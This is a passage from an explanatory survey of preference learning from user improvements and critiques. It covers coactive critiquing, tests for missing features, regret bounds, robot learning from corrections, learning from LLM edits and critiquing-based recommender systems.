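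People can also find it hard to produce an improvement that satisfies all the constraints. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, recommend having the user choose from a set instead, because the solver has already ensured that every option is possible. Their update adds the features of the chosen option and subtracts the average features of the rejected ones. Both this method and the part-by-part one use a fixed set of features. The paper on partial improvements lists exchanging features or explanations with the user as future work.

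### Edits to a language model's text

Writing assistants have made improvement feedback much more common. When someone edits a language model's draft of an email before sending it, the draft and the edited version form the same kind of pair as a proposal and its improvement, and the user does no extra work to provide it.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, use such pairs to train the model itself. Their algorithm, CoRLL, uses direct preference optimization instead of updating a short list of weights. This training method makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. The tests used a stronger model in place of human editors. In one version, it rewrote only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each summary, and the trained model still improved. With another form of simulated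 improvement, GPT-4 rated the trained model's summaries better than the original model's in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for a model trained on comparisons between pairs of its own outputs. These runs used tens of thousands of improvements, so they don't show that the method could adapt to one writer from a few weeks of emails.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit not only expresses a preference but also gives the model an example to imitate and an amount of editing to reduce. Which signal works best depends partly on the user. If people fix only the worst faults in a draft, for instance, imitating their final text can teach the model to produce mediocre work. The proposed system trains several versions of a model on different signals, then tries them out during use and increasingly favours the one whose drafts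 need the least editing. In tests with simulated users, this did better than using any single signal.

Neither system asks why the user made an edit, and neither adds an explicit feature. Training can change a neural network's internal representations, so these systems aren't tied to a short list of features the way a linear learner is. But they have to infer from the edits alone which of the many differences between two texts mattered.

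*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to coactive critiquing. Its system, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a written record of the user's preferences. After a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the model for a description that explains the change, such as "bullet points", and stores it with a representation of the context. For a new request, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar contexts and merges them into one description, which it adds to the prompt. If the user then makes few or no changes, CIPHER stores the merged description.

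This handles cases like the traveller's seasons without a feature for each combination. In the experiments, a simulated user wanted bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages and a tweet-like style with emojis for summaries of research abstracts. The system did not receive the source of each document, so it relied on the similarity between texts. Over 200 rounds, its output needed less editing than that of the other methods tested.

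The list of preferences grows, but its entries have no weights. When two conflict, the outcome depends on how the language model merges them. The system has no equivalent of the separability test to show that something is missing. The model also guesses the reasons. If someone cuts a long paragraph to three bullet points, they may like bullet points or just want a shorter text. The system doesn't ask which, although the user can read the stored description and correct it.

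## How a learner can tell that a feature is missing

In coactive critiquing, the learner asks for a reason only when the separability test fails. Teso and colleagues explain that a learner that asks too rarely may never be able to represent the person's taste, but asking too often wastes the person's effort.

### The test as a linear program

For each comparison i in the record, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. The learner looks for weights w that make w·dᵢ > 0 for every comparison. If no such weights exist, the test fails.

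This is a linear program, a standard problem in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Linear programs allow "at least" but not "strictly more than", so the learner replaces each constraint with w·dᵢ ≥ 1. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, suggests the same rescaling. The rescaling doesn't change the result, because if some weights put every preferred option ahead by at least 0.1, weights ten times as large put every one ahead by at least 1. With 25 features and 50 answers, the program has 25 unknowns and 50 constraints, and an ordinary laptop can solve it in a fraction of a second.

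### What a failed test looks like

A theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873 describes exactly what failure means. One of these two statements is always true, and never both:

- Some weights w satisfy w·dᵢ > 0 for every comparison.
- Some multipliers pᵢ, none of them negative and not all zero, make p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ = 0.

They can't both be true. If the multiplied differences add up to zero, their total score is zero under any weights, but it would be positive if every w·dᵢ were positive.

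We can see why one of them must be true by treating each difference as an arrow from the origin. Suitable weights exist if all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin. If no such surface exists, a person could walk along some of the arrows, one after another, and return to the start. The multipliers are the distances to walk along each arrow.

Suppose a learner's only features are price and distance from the centre. A traveller prefers the Garden, which costs $100 a night and is 4 km out, to each of three other hotels.

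| Rejected hotel | Price | Distance | Price difference, in tens of dollars | Distance difference, in km | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | $70 | 5 km | +3 | −1 | 1 |
| Plaza | $110 | 1 km | −1 | +3 | 1 |
| Tower | $110 | 5 km | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum after multiplying | | | 0 | 0 | |

Any two of these preferences are compatible. Someone who wants only to be central would choose the Garden over the Depot and the Tower, and someone who wants only to save money would choose it over the Plaza and the Tower. A traveller who likes high prices and long distances could even choose it over both the Depot and the Plaza.

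All three preferences together are impossible. The Garden's price and distance are a weighted average of the other hotels' (a quarter Depot, a quarter Plaza and half Tower). Its score is therefore the same average of their scores, and an average can't be higher than every number in it. Cover (1967) makes the same point in general terms in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*. With two features, an option inside the triangle formed by three others can never come first or last.

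A new feature resolves this contradiction only if its differences, after the same multiplication, do not add up to zero. If the Garden is quiet and the other hotels are not, the differences in quietness are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 4 after multiplying. Weights of −1 for every ten dollars, −1 for every kilometre and 3 for quiet then fit all three preferences.

A learner could also use the multipliers to choose which comparisons to ask about. If the Tower came last, the published algorithm would ask why the Garden is better than the Tower, and the traveller could truthfully answer "it's cheaper". The learner could instead show the traveller all four hotels and ask what makes the Garden better than the rest. Every contradictory record contains a contradiction with at most one more comparison than there are features, so the learner would need to ask about at most three comparisons here, and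 at most 26 for a trip planner with 25 features.

A single comparison is enough to show that a feature is missing if the two options match on every feature the learner has. If the Garden and another hotel have the same price and distance, every entry in the difference is zero, and no weights can make w·0 positive. This is an especially good time to ask for a reason, because a true reason must involve a feature the learner doesn't have. The exception is a traveller who has no real preference and picked one of the hotels anyway.

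### When the test passes anyway

Passing the test shows only that some weights fit the answers so far. With enough features, weights can fit even answers that don't depend on those features.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculates how likely this is. Suppose the learner has k features, a person answers each of n comparisons by flipping a coin, and the differences are in general position, meaning that any k of them are linearly independent. Then the chance that some weights fit all n answers equals the chance of getting at most k − 1 heads in n − 1 coin flips. With 25 features and 50 answers, that is the chance of at most 24 heads in 49 flips, which is exactly one half.

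| Random answers, with 25 features | 25 or fewer | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some weights fit them all | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% | 0.2% |

The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out in a page, counts the sets of answers that weights can fit. Start with one such set and add a comparison. If its flat surface in the space of weights cuts through the region that fits the earlier answers, the person can give either new answer without a contradiction. If the surface misses the region, only one answer is consistent. The number of sets for which it cuts through is the same as the total count for a learner with one feature fewer, because weights that lie on the surface have one less degree of freedom. So

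count(n + 1, k) = count(n, k) + count(n, k − 1),

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the coin-flip formula.

Coin flips are an extreme case. If the traveller cares about price and distance as well as noise, sensible weights on price and distance will fit many of the answers, and the missing feature can go undetected for longer. Contradictions can also appear sooner than in the table, for two reasons. True-or-false features often produce differences that aren't in general position, so weights can fit fewer sets of answers. In coactive learning, the person always improves on the learner's highest-scoring option, so each answer goes against the current weights or at best ties with them, whereas a coin flip would go against them only about half the time.

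Comparisons within a small group of options can reveal even less. Cover imagines an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted sum of their attributes, and shows that with k attributes, some choice of weights produces any given ranking of k + 1 paintings in general position. A learner with 25 features could therefore find weights that fit a traveller's complete ranking of 26 hotels, which contains 325 comparisons, whatever the traveller's reasons were.

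This is another drawback of listing many features in advance. With the 325 single features and pairs discussed earlier, a learner could fit 650 random answers half the time. The test also becomes less sensitive each time it leads to a new critique, because the added feature lets the learner fit about two more random answers.

More answers don't help reveal a missing feature if it never varies among the options compared. If every hotel in the traveller's comparisons is quiet, the learner can find the right weights for price and distance, pass every test, and still propose a room above a nightclub in the next city. A feature can also stay hidden if it varies together with a known one, as in the earlier hotel example, where distance served as a proxy for quiet.

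### When a mistake looks like a missing feature

The test assumes that every answer is correct. If a traveller taps the wrong hotel, that one answer can leave no weights that fit the whole record, even if the learner has every feature it needs. A longer record is more likely to contain a mistake, and someone who gets 2% of answers wrong has a 64% chance of making at least one in 50 answers. Not every mistake causes a contradiction, because slightly different weights can often fit a wrong choice between two nearly equal options.

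Coactive critiquing never removes a comparison from its record, so a contradiction remains until a new feature resolves it. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may therefore issue a critique query in every round, but report that this did not happen in practice. They also designed a more sophisticated rule that estimates whether contradictions are more likely to come from noise or missing features, but it brought no improvement in their tests.

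Those results come from simulated users whose mistakes were fairly mild. The simulation added a random error to each of the user's weights, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the weights, so a user would rarely choose a much worse option. The users also had many features that the learner lacked, so a question prompted by a mistake could still uncover something useful. Both conditions may fail for a real person who sometimes misreads the screen and whose criteria the learner mostly knows.

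A needless question wastes time and can also mislead the learner. If the traveller tapped the wrong option and explains that choice without noticing the error, the learner adds their reason as a new feature, which may remove the contradiction by fitting the mistake.

A learner can instead drop a suspicious answer. De Martino (2015), in *The dual of the space of interactions in neural network models*, applies Gordan's theorem this way to a different problem. The data were 31 patterns of activity in 15 neurons from a salamander's retina, and no settings of the model could make all of them stable at once. De Martino searched for sets of patterns that contradicted each other, removed one pattern at random from each set, and continued until the rest were compatible. De Martino chose at random only for simplicity, and advises choosing according to the problem.

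Choosing at random would be risky in preference learning. In the Garden example, the traveller made no mistake, but dropping any one of the three comparisons would make the record consistent, and the learner would then never ask about hotel noise. Repeating one of the comparisons first would be safer. A traveller who tapped the wrong hotel will probably choose differently the second time, while one who wanted a quiet room will give the same answer.

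### Measuring how badly the features fit

The separability test gives the same result whether a record contains one stray answer or many contradictions. In robotics, Bobu and colleagues instead measure how well the best available weights explain a person's behavior, and treat a poor fit as a sign that a feature is missing.

Their method adds a number, β, to the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose. β multiplies the difference in utility between the options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the better option more reliably. Robots that learn from people typically use a fixed β, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights, so they fix the weight vector's length at 1 to make values of β comparable.

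If the learner has the right features, some weights will explain the person's behaviour with a high β. If it doesn't, the behaviour will look close to random whatever the weights. The preferences for the Garden show the difference. With only price and distance, the best fit has a β of about 0.5 and gives the traveller's three choices a combined probability of 15%, compared with 12.5% for three coin flips. Once the learner has a feature for quiet, a high enough β brings that probability as close to 100% as desired.

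For robot arm movements, the model compares what the person did with the many other movements that were possible. Considering all of them would be impractical, so Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 sample movements, 19 sets of weights and nine values of β. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

### Tests with a robot arm

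In the first tests, 12 people guided a robot's arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop.

When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which depended on a feature the robot lacked, the estimate stayed spread over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The method worked as intended in both cases.

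Two further tests produced the same kinds of error as the separability test. The participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but the demonstrations started from a different position, and some happened to avoid the laptop too. From those demonstrations, the robot inferred with a high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered β because the others passed close to the laptop.

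In the last test, people tried to keep the cup near the table, and the robot did have a feature for this. The ideal movement under that feature lowers the cup immediately and then carries it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration gave no clear result even though no feature was missing. Using all 12 demonstrations together, the robot identified the right feature with a reasonably high β.

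Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for people who push the arm while it is moving. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone pushes straight down, the two are almost the same, and the push is probably about the distance from the table. If someone twists the cup upright and happens to lower it a little, most of the effort didn't change that distance. The estimate of β falls as this extra effort grows. In a test using pushes from another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting.

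The robot then used the estimate to set how much it learned from each push. In a study with 12 participants, it carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the new method kept the robot's movements significantly closer to the intended ones than a method with a fixed β, which changed weights unrelated to the correction. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still has no feature for the angle.

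A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the model of how people behave may be wrong instead, as with the gradual movements towards the table. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot tell these two problems apart. Experimenters also need to calibrate the method's parameters with examples in which they already know whether the robot has the relevant feature.

### From detection to a question

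In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature when a correction's β falls below the threshold. It adds the feature with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the correction it couldn't explain. These steps are almost the same as in coactive critiquing, except that the person demonstrates the feature by moving the robot's arm instead of describing it. The robot can also ask after a single correction, while the separability test usually requires a contradiction between several answers.

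*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a warning sign that is closer to the separability test. The robot starts with a limited region of possible parameters for its objective, and the person's corrections narrow that region. The paper proves that if the starting region contains no suitable parameters, the remaining region shrinks to a set with no volume on the original boundary. The robot therefore tracks the centre of the remaining region and stops with a warning if that centre ends up very close to the original boundary. The paper treats this only as a sign of likely trouble, and correct parameters that lie near the boundary could also trigger the warning.

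More recent work from Bobu's group, such as *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deals with underspecified features instead of missing ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes the robot starts with a set of candidate features. Its questions can reveal that the robot has misjudged one of these features, but they aren't designed to discover one outside the set.

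## What can be proved, and what simulations found

Answering questions about reasons takes effort, so the learner's proposals should improve enough to justify it. Teso and colleagues support their method with a proof and two simulations. The proof gives an upper bound on the learner's average utility loss, but this bound shrinks to zero only if the features the learner lacks play a smaller and smaller part in the person's improvements to its proposals.

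### Average regret and informative feedback

Let u* be the person's true utility, x* their best option and xₜ the learner's proposal in round t. The average regret over T rounds is

(1/T) × Σ [u*(x*) − u*(xₜ)].

The learner never sees these utilities, which serve only to analyse it.

Feedback is α-informative if each improvement recovers at least a fraction α of the regret. Real people sometimes fall short of that, so Shivaswamy and Joachims add an error term ξₜ:

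u*(x̄ₜ) − u*(xₜ) ≥ α × [u*(x*) − u*(xₜ)] − ξₜ

Suppose the best trip is worth 10, the proposal is worth 4 and α is 0.5. The improvement should then add at least 3. If it adds only 1, ξₜ is 2, and if it makes the trip worse by 1, ξₜ is 4. Large enough errors make the inequality hold for any feedback, so it leads to a useful guarantee only when the errors are small.

### The two bounds

The bounds use two more quantities. R is the greatest length that an option's list of feature values can have, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. ‖w*‖ is the length of the person's true weights. For coactive learning, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

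average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ.

For coactive critiquing, Teso and colleagues prove a bound with one extra term:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ + (1/αT) Σ ηₜ.

Here ηₜ is the part of the improvement in round t that comes from features the learner has not yet acquired. In the New York example, swapping Central Park for the MoMA in January raises the traveller's utility by 0.5. The higher price contributes −1.5 and "indoor in winter" contributes 2. If the learner lacks the winter feature, ηₜ is 2, which is four times the whole gain. If it asks for the reason, ηₜ is 0 even in that round, because it adds the feature before updating the weights. When an improvement makes the missing features worse overall, ηₜ is negative, which lowers the bound.

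### The proof in three steps

The proof tracks the learner's weights, w, from round to round. Each update adds d to w, where d is the difference in features between the improved option and the proposal.

1. The weights grow slowly. An update changes their squared length from w·w to w·w + 2w·d + d·d. The middle term is never positive, because the proposal had the highest score under w. A new critique doesn't affect this, since its weight starts at zero. The last term is at most 4R², because neither option's feature list is longer than R. After T rounds, the squared length of w is therefore at most 4R²T, and its length is at most 2R√T.

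2. The person's improvements pull the weights towards w*. Each update raises w*·w by the part of the true utility gain that the learner's features can express, which is the whole gain minus ηₜ. After T rounds, w*·w equals the sum of all the gains minus the sum of all the ηₜ.

3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects these results. It limits w*·w to the product of the two lengths, so the total gain minus Σηₜ is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Since the feedback is α-informative, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus Σξₜ. Rearranging and dividing by αT gives the bound.

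If the learner has every feature and the person makes no mistakes, large improvements can't continue forever, because they would make w*·w grow in proportion to T and, by the first step, it can grow no faster than in proportion to √T.

The proof doesn't use the separability test, so the same bound holds for a learner that asks for reasons in every round, at random, or never. Asking affects the bound only through ηₜ.

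### When the extra term fades

If R = ‖w*‖ = 1, α = 0.5 and the person makes no mistakes, the first term is 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.2 after 400 rounds and 0.1 after 1,600. If ηₜ is also 0.05 in every round, the last term always adds 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The bound is 0.3 after 400 rounds and 0.2 after 1,600, and it never falls below 0.1.

The bound therefore guarantees vanishing regret only if the average of ηₜ goes to zero. Teso and colleagues argue that asking for the most important reason helps because it removes the largest term from ηₜ. This is true in the round when the learner asks, but in later rounds the same feature may contribute a negative amount, in which case having acquired it makes ηₜ larger. Nobody can calculate ηₜ in advance, because it depends on the person's true weights and on what the learner will propose.

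The average can also shrink towards zero without the learner acquiring the missing feature. In the hotel example, the learner has features for price and distance but not for quiet. Suppose it starts in the first city with weights of zero and proposes the Station, and the traveller always replaces its proposal with the Park. Under the coactive update, the learner makes five mistakes and then proposes the Park every time. ηₜ is 4 in two of those five rounds and 0 in every other round, so its average and the average regret both shrink towards zero. But the learner has only learned to favour distant hotels, so in the second city it still proposes the Airport, and ηₜ rises again.

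The bound does not limit the number of critiques. If every reply named a new feature, the learner would eventually have them all, but that could take 92 questions in the simulated trip planner. The theorem also assumes that the person's true features form a fixed, finite list and that every critique names a feature on that list, so it doesn't cover someone whose preferences form during the conversation.

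### Rectangles and trips

Both simulations used a program in place of human users. In each task, it simulated 20 users with randomly drawn weights. In response to a request for an improvement, the program made the smallest change that raised the user's utility, so as not to give the method an unfair advantage. In response to a request for a reason, it picked one of the user's true features at random, favouring those that contributed most to the improvement. This reply was already a computable feature, so the learner did not have to interpret language.

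In the first task, the options were the 10,000 points of a 100-by-100 grid containing 50 rectangles. Each feature was 1 for a point inside a particular rectangle and −1 for a point outside it. The critiquing learner started with two features and reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, when it had about 30. A coactive learner that had all 50 features from the start needed 11 rounds. Coactive learners with a random 80% of the features or fewer never reached zero. The critiquing learner overtook the 80% learner after 18 rounds, when it had acquired 14 features and the other had 40.

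These results show that a learner can do well with a well-chosen part of the full list. But it may have to ask for reasons often, since acquiring about 30 features in 41 rounds means asking in roughly seven rounds out of ten. A median of zero means that at least half of the simulated users received their best option, but the others may not have.

The theoretical bound is much too loose to predict these speeds. With 50 features of 1 or −1, R is about 7.1, and the randomly drawn weight vectors have about the same length. Even with α = 1 and no mistakes, the first term of the bound is about 100/√T, or 30 after 11 rounds. The fully informed learner had reached zero loss by then. Being on the wrong side of one rectangle adds about 1.6 to the loss on average, so the bound still allows a loss equal to about 19 such errors.

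Teso and colleagues also used the rectangles to compare the separability test with rules that asked for a reason at random, with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in each round. Asking every time gave the lowest loss, meaning the best proposals. The separability test came second, ahead of the 75% rule, and needed fewer critiques than either. Random asking isn't a demanding baseline, though. A simple schedule that asks in every early round and then stops might also do well, but the experiment did not include one.

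The second task was to plan a trip of length 10 using real data on towns and activities in Trentino, northern Italy. The learner started with the 25 features described earlier and could acquire 92 more, including total cost, travel time and the number of regions visited. (The paper gives each simulated user 127 weights, although these features add up to 117.) The critiquing learner overtook a coactive learner with 40% of the features at about round 40, and from round 50 it did about as well as one with 60%. Learners with 60% or more of the features improved faster at the beginning.

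Teso and colleagues contrast the roughly 20 features the critiquing learner acquired with the 60% learner's 75 or so. But the critiquing learner also started with 25 features, so the fairer comparison is about 45 with 75. That is still considerably fewer, and it supports the claim that features people name are more useful than features drawn at random. But a human designer wouldn't draw features at random. Most travellers care about cost, for example, so a designer would probably include it from the start. In the simulation, every feature had the same chance of mattering, so that kind of foresight was impossible.

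### Faster guarantees for learning from choices

The coactive learning bound guarantees that the average regret approaches zero, but it allows the total to grow without limit. With R, ‖w*‖ and α all equal to 1 and no mistakes, the total regret is at most 2√T. Recent work on a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimization, has removed this growth. In that problem, the learner recommends an option from a set each round, sees which one the user chooses, and tries to learn the weights behind the choices.

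*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a bound on total regret proportional to d ln T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. Other researchers had found bounds that don't depend on T, but either the bound or the computing time grew exponentially with d. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm with a bound proportional to d and independent of T. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) improved the bound to one proportional to √d, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. That constant was about two million, and the method had no proven polynomial limit on its running time. *Optimal and Efficient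 Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, October 2026) solved both problems with an efficient algorithm whose total regret stays below 13√d.

The algorithms of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues record the directions in which past choices have already informed the weights. They take long steps in new directions and short steps in familiar ones, while the coactive update always adds the full difference in features. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also deletes part of the record when its estimate has moved far since that part was recorded.

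Both guarantees apply to coactive improvements, because they require only that the user's choice be at least as good as the recommendation. They limit how far the learner falls short of the user's choices, and dividing that limit by α gives a limit on how far it falls short of the best options. With 25 features, α = 0.5 and lengths of at most 1, the newer bound on total regret is about 130. The older coactive bound is 4√T, which is lower for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, so it may be more useful for one person planning trips. After 10,000 rounds, the newer bound limits average regret to about 0.013, compared with 0.04 for the coactive bound.

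All these results assume fixed weights over a fixed set of features, and the improvement depends on that assumption. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no coactive learner can beat an average regret of order 1/√T in general. Their proof uses a case where every round depends on a new feature, so there are as many features as rounds. This is consistent with the newer bound, because √d then equals √T. But a learner whose relevant features keep increasing with every round is not guaranteed a finite total regret.

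One version of Cai and colleagues' algorithm comes closer to a growing feature set. Its bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the user's choices differ from the recommendations, and the algorithm doesn't need that number in advance. A designer could therefore list many features without weakening the guarantee, as long as the choices involve only a few independent combinations of them. The learner still has to compute every listed feature from the start, so this doesn't help with a criterion that nobody listed.

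Other results allow for imperfect choices. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, November 2026) gives a bound that rises with the square root of the total utility the user loses through poor choices. Cai and colleagues allow some feedback to contradict the user's weights and prove a bound proportional to d + C, where C is the total size of the contradictions. A missing feature can produce the same kind of contradiction. If the planner's only feature is price, the swap to the MoMA appears to make the traveller 1.5 worse off. If the missing feature keeps causing contradictions of this size, C grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the guarantee no longer implies that the average regret approaches zero.

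### Guarantees for learning from explanations

A separate line of theory studies explanations directly, but in classification rather than preference learning. In discriminative feature feedback, a learner labels a new example and cites an earlier example with the same label. If the label is wrong, a teacher corrects it and names a feature that separates the two examples. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) give the example of a learner that labels a horse as a zebra and cites a picture of a zebra. The teacher answers that the new animal has no stripes.

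In learning with discriminative feature feedback, the learner receives an explanation only when it makes a mistake, so a limit on mistakes also limits the number of explanations. The coactive critiquing bound doesn't limit that number. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) assumes that the examples fall into m groups and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. It proves that the learner makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes if the teacher departs from these rules k times. With ten groups, the limit is 90 mistakes plus ten for each departure. It doesn't depend on the number of possible features, which *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) notes can be unbounded in the original setting.

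Bar Oz and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner that sees only the correct labels can keep making mistakes without limit, while one that also receives explanations makes at most one mistake. But they also prove that when the teacher can make mistakes, no general method guarantees that the learner's excess errors become negligible over time, even for problems that are easy with a perfect teacher.

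*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to feedback in ordinary language. In one example, each step of a hidden solution has a fixed number of possibilities. With five steps and ten possibilities per step, the paper's measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if the feedback reveals only whether the whole answer is right. It falls to about 50 if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to about 5 if it also corrects that step.

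Their learner chooses among written descriptions of the user, for example that the user enjoys recent fantasy films. These are much more flexible than a list of features, but the guarantee assumes that the true description is among the candidates and that the learner knows how each description would score every option. Misra and colleagues make a similar assumption in their regret bound for learning from edits, which applies to a fixed set of candidate models. If none of the candidates can represent what the person wants, neither guarantee applies.

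## Critiquing-based recommenders and what they show people

The proofs and simulations of coactive critiquing assume that the person has a reason ready when the learner asks. People often think of a reason only after they see an option that brings it to mind. Designers of critiquing-based recommenders, which show products and let people object to particular properties, have faced this problem since the early 1980s and have tested several solutions on real users.

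### From RABBIT to travel planners

Critiquing began with databases. Williams and Tou (1982) describe RABBIT, an interface built at Xerox for people with only a vague idea of what they are looking for. The user starts with a partial description, such as "computer", and RABBIT displays one matching item with its attributes. If the item is wrong, the program relies on the user to say why. The user picks an attribute and requires it, prohibits it, asks for alternatives, narrows it or describes it in more detail.

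Williams and Tou argue that casual users don't know which attributes a database records or what words it uses for them. Someone looking for a red car can't tell whether the database lists colours, or whether it uses "red" or "crimson". An example from the database shows both. But people can criticize only the attributes they see, and RABBIT displays only those that fit the current description. A search for "product" brings up the name, manufacturer and cost, while the disk and processor appear only after the user adds "computer". Williams and Tou did not report any tests with users.

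In the 1990s, a family of systems called FindMe turned this into a way to shop. *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1996) describes one of them, RentMe, which helped people find apartments in Chicago. The user looks at one option and presses a button, called a tweak, such as "cheaper" or "nicer". According to *The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999), the program then discards every product that doesn't satisfy the tweak, sorts the rest by their similarity to the current product, and shows the most similar ones. It measures similarity by going through a list of goals in a fixed order. For Entree, a restaurant guide that went online in 1996, the order was cuisine, price, quality and atmosphere.

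In Burke's example, a wine buyer looks at a $45 Pinot Noir and presses "Less $$". The program shows another highly rated Pinot Noir that costs $10 less. The buyer can do this without naming a budget, so the program doesn't learn what the budget is.

Two travel planners from the same period kept a record of what the user had said. Linden, Hanks and Lesh's Automated Travel Assistant (ATA, 1997) let people add constraints to a trip and showed the three best matching flights. SmartClient, which Pu and Faltings presented in *Enriching buyers' experiences* (2000), was designed to let buyers work out their needs while looking at products, instead of stating them first. SmartClient showed up to 30 itineraries at once and added each critique to a list that the traveller could see and change, according to Pu and Chen's *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*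 (2008).

### Why a recommender needs a memory

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) uses seven rental listings to compare a system that only moves from one item to the next with one that keeps a record of the user's stated preferences. A student wants low rent, an unfurnished home and a walk of less than 10 minutes to the university, but at first she mentions only the rent. Listing 4 is her best option, given how she would trade off these wishes.

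The last two columns below add invented penalties to the example. A furnished home counts as 300 francs more expensive, and so does a home 10 or more minutes away.

| Listing | Rent, in francs | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Rent plus furniture penalty | Plus distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | yes | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | yes | 800 | 1,100 |
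| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | no | 600 | 900 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | no | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | no | 650 | 950 |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | no | 800 | 800 |

A system without a memory first shows listing 1, the cheapest. The student objects to the furniture, and the system moves to the most similar unfurnished home, listing 3. She says it is too far away. The system then shows listing 7, which is closer and, like listing 3, an apartment. She says it is too expensive, and the system goes back to listing 3. If she repeats her complaint about the distance, she will see listing 7 again. She will never see listing 4, even though she has given a sensible answer each time.

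The loop arises when the system measures similarity by comparing the type of home first and the distance second. If it compared rent first, it would go straight from listing 3 to listing 4, because they cost the same. But another student with different wishes could still get stuck, because the system discards each complaint after acting on it.

A system with a preference model keeps all three wishes. With rent alone, listing 1 ranks first. When the student adds "unfurnished", listings 3 and 4 tie for first place at 600. When she adds the distance, listing 4 ranks first by 200.

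A memory prevents the loop, but the system also needs penalties that roughly match how much each wish is worth to the student. If the penalties were only 50 francs each, listing 1 would cost 500 in total and stay in first place, however clearly she had stated her wishes.

Later versions of the simpler design also added a memory. In incremental critiquing, each new recommendation must fit the user's earlier critiques as well as the latest one. Chen's *Critiquing-based Recommender Systems and User Experiences* includes this method in an overview of the field. It would have taken the student from listing 7 to listing 4, the only cheaper home that is both unfurnished and within 10 minutes.

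### Critiques as soft constraints

Many wishes are less strict than "unfurnished". Someone who wants at least 30 square metres might accept 28 if everything else is right. Viappiani and colleagues therefore represent each critique as a soft constraint, a function that gives every option a number for how badly it violates the wish. For a wish of at least 30 square metres with a tolerance of 5, the violation for a home of x square metres is

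c(x) = min(1, max(0, 0.2 × (30 − x))).

A home of 30 square metres or more has a violation of 0, one of 28 has 0.4, and one of 25 or less has the maximum of 1. The system can then rank the options by their total violation. If the student later says she doesn't want to clean more than 50 square metres, she adds a second constraint on the same attribute.

If each violation has a weight, the weighted total is a linear utility with the sign reversed. Each critique acts as a new feature, much as in coactive critiquing, but the weights are either standard values chosen to suit most people or ratings that users supply, not values inferred from users' improvements.

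Such weights are bound to be wrong for some people, so the system shows several of the best options and lets the user choose among them. Pu and Chen report that when a person states up to five preferences, showing 5 to 20 options is typically enough to include their true favourite. The number needed doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, but it rises quickly as people state more preferences.

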